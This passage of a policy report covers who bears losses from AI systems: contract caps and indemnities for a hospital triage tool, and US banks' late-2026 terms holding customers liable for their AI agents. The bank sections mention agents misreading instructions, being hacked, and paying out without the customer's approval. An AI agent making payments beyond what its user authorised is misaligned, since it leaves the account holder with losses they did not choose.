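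Digital Policy Alert lists the monitoring duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Most of the requirements that this monitoring would check do not apply to those products until two years later. The delay matters less for the triage tool because medical-device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

### How contracts divide the loss

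Commercial software contracts usually limit what the supplier owes the customer, often to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the hospital pays €40,000 a year for the triage tool under such a cap. The child in case A, whose damage is €600,000, sues only the hospital and wins. Even if the harm was mostly due to the missing age check, the hospital can recover no more than €40,000 from the company under the contract and bears the other €560,000. If the family sues the company instead and proves a defect, the company pays the €600,000 and then claims against the hospital, whose own liability may not be capped. The final division between the two businesses can therefore depend on which one the family sued.

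Indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses from certain claims, often depend on how the customer used the product. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI assistants, but only if they used the products' built-in safety filters. A triage company could make a similar offer for patient claims, provided a nurse reviews every score. The hospital in the second version of case A would then have a financial reason to keep the review.

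A use restriction, such as a clause that forbids use on children, makes such use a breach of contract. The company can then end the hospital's licence or claim its losses, but only if it finds out. If the company has no way of detecting a breach, the restriction mainly helps it defend itself later.

None of these terms binds the child's family, and the company can't use the hospital's indemnity as a reason to delay paying them. Even between businesses, British law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. But the Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer give up its right to recover money from a small firm that supplied defective software for its product, though the victim can still claim against that firm.

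### Banks and their customers' AI agents

The situation is different when the person who suffers the loss did accept the terms. In November 2026 several large American banks changed their terms for customers who let AI agents into their accounts. JPMorgan, Citibank, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens now hold the customer who authorised an agent responsible for its errors, according to Qué!'s *JPMorgan, Citibank y Bank of America avisan* (2026). Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo followed on 24 November and that the banks are building their own AI assistants. Wells Fargo's agreement treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). Citibank's customers are responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026).

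Calabresi's test supports part of this, because the customer chose to hand over the login details and a bank that receives a correctly authorised payment cannot tell whether the agent misinterpreted its instructions. It supports the rest less well. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses. A customer who asks an agent to pay the electricity bill has little control over how it does so, and even less over whether a criminal hacks it. The agent's developer could prevent many of these losses by requiring confirmation before each payment, but the banks' terms do not bind the developer.

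Banks can also see more than their terms suggest. In October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the bank refuses access when it detects one using a customer's credentials (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A bank that can detect an agent at login is well placed to stop a payment the agent should not make, but it has less reason to do so if the customer always bears the loss.

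Consumer law may limit these terms. The American Electronic Fund Transfer Act caps consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, and a contract cannot waive that protection. But a transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the access details to the person who made it. It is unclear whether software counts as such a person, and a hacker who takes over the agent is a different case.

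Two other approaches would make departures easier to see or prevent. Meta, whose Muse agent connects to financial accounts, is working with the company Sierra on a standard that would let an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. The German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.
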